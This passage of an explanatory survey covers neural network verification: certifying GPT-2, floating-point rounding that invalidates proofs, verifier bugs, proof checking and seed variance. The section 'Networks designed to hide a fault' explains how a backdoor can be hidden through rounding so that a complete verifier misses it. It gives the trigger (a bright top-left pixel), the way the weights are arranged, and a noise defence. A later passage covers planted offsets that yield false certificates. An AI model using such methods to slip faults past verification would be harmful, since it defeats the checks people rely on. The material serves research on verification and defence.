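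*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost precision. Its method keeps each query and key as a polynomial in the input changes instead of a range, so the product above stays 1 − x². It also keeps the rule that the attention weights add up to 1. Normalisation limits the bounds too, because with d values per token, no normalised value can exceed √(d − 1) in size. For GPT-2 small, a language model with 768 values per token, that is about 28. This limit stops the bounds from growing without end, but it is far too loose to prove much.

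Depth is still a problem. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method layer by layer to a small four-layer transformer, it proved nothing about the last two layers. They got further by approximating all the layers at once with a linear function, based on the derivatives at the original input, and adding a term for the remaining error.

### Guarantees for language models

The largest language model whose final output Zhang and colleagues tried to certify is GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters. They know of no earlier verification from input to output at that size. They tried to prove that the most likely next token stays the same when every number in every token's embedding can change by up to 0.002. The dimensions given in the paper imply inputs of eight tokens. The method certified that the predicted token stays ahead of the 19 next most likely ones on 45 of 50 inputs, and an attack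 succeeded on the other five. When the predicted token was compared with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the method certified only 20 of the 50. Each input took about 18 seconds.

These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method bounds the error of its linear approximation by estimating it from samples and doubling the result. Zhang and colleagues report no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, BERT-tiny. They also provide a strict bound that needs no sampling, but on their four-layer test network it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, so using it would probably leave few certificates.

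The guarantees are stricter for the first attention layer, where there are no earlier layers to approximate. The method tried to certify that the other token a given token attends to most stays the same. It succeeded in 70.2% of cases for changes of up to 0.001, and an attack showed that no method could exceed 72.7%. The second-layer results again rely on the sampled estimate. The method certified 47.9% of cases there, compared with 0.2% for ordinary CROWN bounds and an upper bound of 78.1% from the attack. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), with perturbations half as large, it certified 41.1% of second-layer cases, and the attack's upper bound was 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

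Such results can still reveal differences between parts of a model. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (separate attention calculations) in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated names. For changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head's behaviour on all 60 test sentences but the other's on only one.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model" and check GPT-2 one layer at a time. They test whether a simpler stand-in network, which researchers use to interpret a layer, behaves like that layer. For each token, they form the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. Because a verifier can't carry this region through the earlier layers, they run the model on altered sentences and build a new region around the values that reach each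 layer. The proof covers everything in that region, but altered sentences they didn't run could produce values outside it. In an early layer, they proved that the stand-in's output differs from the true values by less than 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, about as much as altering a sentence can change those values. The gap grew in later layers. Training the stand-in for verification reduced the proved limit by about 90% in a middle layer.

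In the competition's SafeNLP text problems, a separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verified network is a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. Each proof covers a range of values for each of the 30 numbers, but not the language model that produces them.

GPT-2 dates from 2019. Ladner and Althoff ran attacks on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with about 2.6 billion parameters, roughly 21 times as many as GPT-2 small. Many large language models now in use have hundreds of billions of parameters and read prompts of thousands of tokens. Attention can compare every pair of tokens, so going from eight tokens to a thousand raises the number of pairs from 64 to a million.

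The small size of the verified perturbations is an equally large gap. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so their certificates don't cover replacing even one word, the smallest change a user can make. A better verifier would not necessarily close this gap, because models are often not robust to word replacements. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

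## What a proof does not cover

Most verifiers model a network as if it calculated with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers run networks in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation to a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 2²⁵, or about 34 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 4 apart.

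In the example network, the margin at (1, 0.5) is 1.5. Suppose one layer adds 2²⁵ to the margin and the next subtracts it. With real numbers, the margin is still 1.5. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁵ + 1.5 rounds to 2²⁵, so the subtraction leaves a margin of 0.

Rounding can also break general properties. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, z/(1 + |z|), never decreases as z grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) shows that its 32-bit version falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.000003.

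The order of additions matters too. In the 64-bit format, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, because rounding removes each 1 in turn, while 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) gives the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2. Different processors often add in different orders, so one network can give different outputs on different machines. A verifier can allow for rounding by moving its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, but the resulting bounds may hold for only one order. In an example from slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2026), the interval for 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) contains only the exact answer, so it excludes the 2⁵³ that another order produces. In the same slides, Continental announces a verifier designed to handle different orders.

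### Adversarial examples for verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found adversarial examples inside regions that MIPVerify, a complete mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, had declared safe. They tested small convolutional classifiers for MNIST, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2/255. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test images and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

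Rounding errors are tiny, so Jia and Rinard first had to find inputs where a tiny error would matter:

1. Darken a certified image until MIPVerify can only just certify it. Ideally, reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would lose the certificate.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the region where the margin is almost as low as possible. This margin is close to zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ around that point, without leaving the region, and keep those that lower the margin the real program computes.

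They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with five versions of the convolution code in PyTorch, a widely used software library, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with Winograd convolution, a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors, but for only 6 with another GPU method. The attack failed when the verifier ran out of time or its arithmetic differed too much from the program's, because either problem left a margin too large for rounding errors to overcome.

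CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify an image whose smallest margin is almost zero. Loose bounds do not always protect against rounding errors, however. Jia and Rinard also built a network with a ReLU that is always off in real arithmetic, but only barely. The other logit is 10⁻⁷, so a rounding error that turns the ReLU on very slightly can change the class. CROWN certified this network, but Jia and Rinard found adversarial inputs for all five versions of the code.

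Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the size of the error depends on the network, and an attacker who designs the network can make the error much larger.

### Networks designed to hide a fault

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding to hide a backdoor. The maximum value of one neuron in their network is the sum of ω, −ω and 1, where ω is about 10¹⁷. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify adds the terms in a different order, rounds away the 1 and gets 0, so it treats the neuron as permanently off.

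They added this neuron as a switch to the MNIST network for which Tjeng and colleagues had found that 4.38% of images were misclassified or open to attack. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch changes the network's answer to the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. Each pixel could be changed by up to 0.1, which is enough to trigger the switch on any image. The correct figure was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

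A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but an attacker can spread it over many layers. With 50 layers, the weights only need to average about 2. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues added random noise of up to one part in a billion to every weight, which didn't affect accuracy. The noise disables the backdoor about half the time. In a test where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify now detected it on 98.3% of the images. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

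Rounding errors can also make Lipschitz certificates false. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that earlier researchers had formally proved correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so rounding errors arise only in the network. On ordinary networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. At the usual radii, an attack refuted none of the test images' certificates.

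Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. The attack found adversarial examples for 24 of those. Similar changes to the other networks produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

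A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's own certifier separately calculates how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the region, and requires the margin to cover that too. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the certificates that the attacks refuted. Few images lose their certificates, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment restore most of the lost certificates.

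Rounding therefore seems to be a small risk at the usual radii for a network its owner trained in the ordinary way, but the risk is much greater if the network comes from a supplier with a reason to cheat.

### False proofs from bugs

Programming errors can also produce false proofs. Zhou and colleagues found false proofs from three verifiers by running them on networks with planted adversarial examples. Two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, shared a fault in average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library that computes their bounds was written as if each window starts where the last one ends, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when windows overlapped or had gaps between them. On one network, both tools returned false proofs for all nine properties with planted counterexamples when splitting on ReLUs. The library's developers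 fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 19 of 20 problems on two vision transformers, and for all ten problems on a network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspect that the fault lies in its connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown. None of the tools reported a false proof on the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, so the bugs were in the tools' support for less common operations.

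Zhou and colleagues included ordinary problems in their benchmark so that developers couldn't assume every problem has a counterexample. The version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lacked this safeguard because its public description said that every problem has one.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs in C, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and determined the correct answer for each. Eight general software verifiers were right on an average of 11% of the programs and wrong on 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong, counting both false alarms and false proofs. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

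### Checking counterexamples

Near a class boundary, rounding can make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions of the verification competition therefore accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem. In the example network, with the input (1, 0.5) and a radius of 0.74995, the smallest margin is 0.0001, so a proof of robustness is correct. If the rules allow an extra 0.0001 on the input, another tool can submit (1, −0.25005), where the margin is −0.0001. The rules would count both answers as correct, although they contradict each other.

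In 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on the input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the reference software and sorted the counterexamples by the output:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had reported a proof lost points.
- If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample went into a separate category, "correct with tolerance". The tool got full points, but the result didn't count against a tool that had reported a proof.

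At a radius of 0.74998, for example, the smallest margin is 0.00004. One tool could submit (1, −0.24998) as a counterexample while another proved robustness, and both would get full points despite contradicting each other. The borderline counterexample can't lower the other tool's score. The reference software also rounds, so a point extremely close to the boundary might be classified differently on another machine.

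### Checking proofs

The competition has no comparable check for proofs, and accepts a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some verifiers record their proof steps so that a separate program can check them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers built for speed are too complex to prove correct, while a checker can be relatively simple.

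The example at radius 0.5 has a short certificate. A counterexample would need g ≤ 0. When z2 ≥ 0, g equals 2x2 + 0.5, and doubling the bound x2 ≥ 0 gives g ≥ 0.5. When z2 ≤ 0, g equals x1 + x2 + 0.5, and adding the bounds x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0 gives g ≥ 1. Both results contradict g ≤ 0. The certificate records the split and the multipliers, which are 2 in the first case and 1 and 1 in the second. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every value of z2 and repeats the arithmetic. By Farkas's lemma, such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints have no solution.

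Marabou can produce these certificates, but its proofs are very large because they have to record the bounds it deduces from ReLUs during the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average proof for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks contained about 302,000 sets of multipliers. With five hours and 16 GB of memory per problem, Marabou settled 123 of 180 problems and ran out of memory on the other 57. Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition, which didn't require certificates. On an MNIST network with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, checking a proof took 1,633 seconds on average, compared with 1,278 seconds for verification.

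Most of the recorded bounds were unnecessary. Isac and colleagues trace which ones each contradiction depends on and delete the rest during the search. On ACAS Xu, this removed about 80% of the average proof, eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of settled problems to 151. Across six benchmarks, their best method shortened proofs by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but usually increased verification time by 7% to 20%.

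*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests first establishing the property with an ordinary verifier, then writing the proof for a simplified network. A second proof shows that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

Marabou includes its own proof checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a separate checker that its developers proved correct, the first such checker for neural network verification. Such a checker can detect errors in the verifier's search, but the certificates describe a network that calculates with real numbers, so they don't cover rounding in the running program.

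### Changes outside the region

Even a correct proof covers only the region in its specification. On CIFAR-10, researchers often use an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 or an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Neither region contains the other, so a certificate for one doesn't imply a certificate for the other. A single value can change by 36 brightness steps in the ℓ2 region but by only two in the ℓ∞ region. Changing all 3,072 values by two steps stays within the ℓ∞ region but gives an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255, which is outside the ℓ2 region.

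Many everyday changes to an image fall outside the regions these proofs cover. Brightening a picture by a tenth of the full range changes each pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white, which is the largest ℓ∞ distance possible. A slight rotation or change of scale can do the same. Increasing the radius ε does not solve this, because every image is within 0.5 of uniform grey on a scale from 0 to 1. If the regions around a 3 and an 8 both had a radius of 0.5, both would contain the grey image, and the network can't give it both labels.

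In 2017, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues proposed letting users choose the manipulations. Their approach fits these changes better than a ball does, but in their image tests the tool only changed individual values by fixed steps.

Current verifiers can prove robustness to some of these changes. A uniform change in brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, so the verifier can treat b as the only input and split its range into small intervals. In the example network, adding b to both coordinates of (1, 0.5) gives z1 = 1.5 + 2b and leaves z2 at 0.5. The margin is ReLU(1.5 + 2b), which is positive for every b above −0.75, so no amount of brightening changes the decision, even though every square around this point with a half-width above 0.75 contains points of class B. Rotation is harder because pixel values depend on the angle in a complicated way. A proof for brightness doesn't cover rotation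 or any other change its author left out.

### Differences between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on images of the surface of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. The Mars networks sorted images by whether they showed frost. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

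| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, yet the gap between the most and least certifiable networks reached 83 points. Le and Cao compared this variation with the gains in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points. The papers that introduced BRONet and LipNeXt were among the 11, and their largest gains were 2.7 and 8 points.

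The comparison probably overstates the problem for those papers. Le and Cao's networks were not trained for certification, and the radii were in the range where the certified share falls steeply. For example, if most safe radii were about 0.0065 in one network and 0.0075 in another, the first would certify few images at 0.007 and the second would certify most. Some of the variation may also come from differences in how often the verifier ran out of time. Networks trained for certification can vary far less. In Yujia Huang and colleagues' three runs of their CIFAR-10 ReLU network, the best certified accuracy was only about 0.3 points above the average.

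Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that did well on 50 of the images did well on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST but as low as 0.311 for Mars, although with so few images, chance may explain part of the weak result. A developer can train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates, because each proof still holds for that network. But the developer should measure its certified accuracy on new images, since its high score may be partly due to luck.

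The seed matters more when researchers use certified accuracy to compare training methods. If each method's certified accuracy has a standard deviation of s points across seeds, the difference between two n-run averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s = 1 and three runs per method, this is 0.8 points, so a gain of 2.7 points would be convincing. With s = 6, the standard error is 2.7 points even with ten runs per method, so the same gain could easily be due to chance. A single run of each method gives no estimate of s. A fair comparison needs several seeds per method and the same images, norm, radius and time limit for both.
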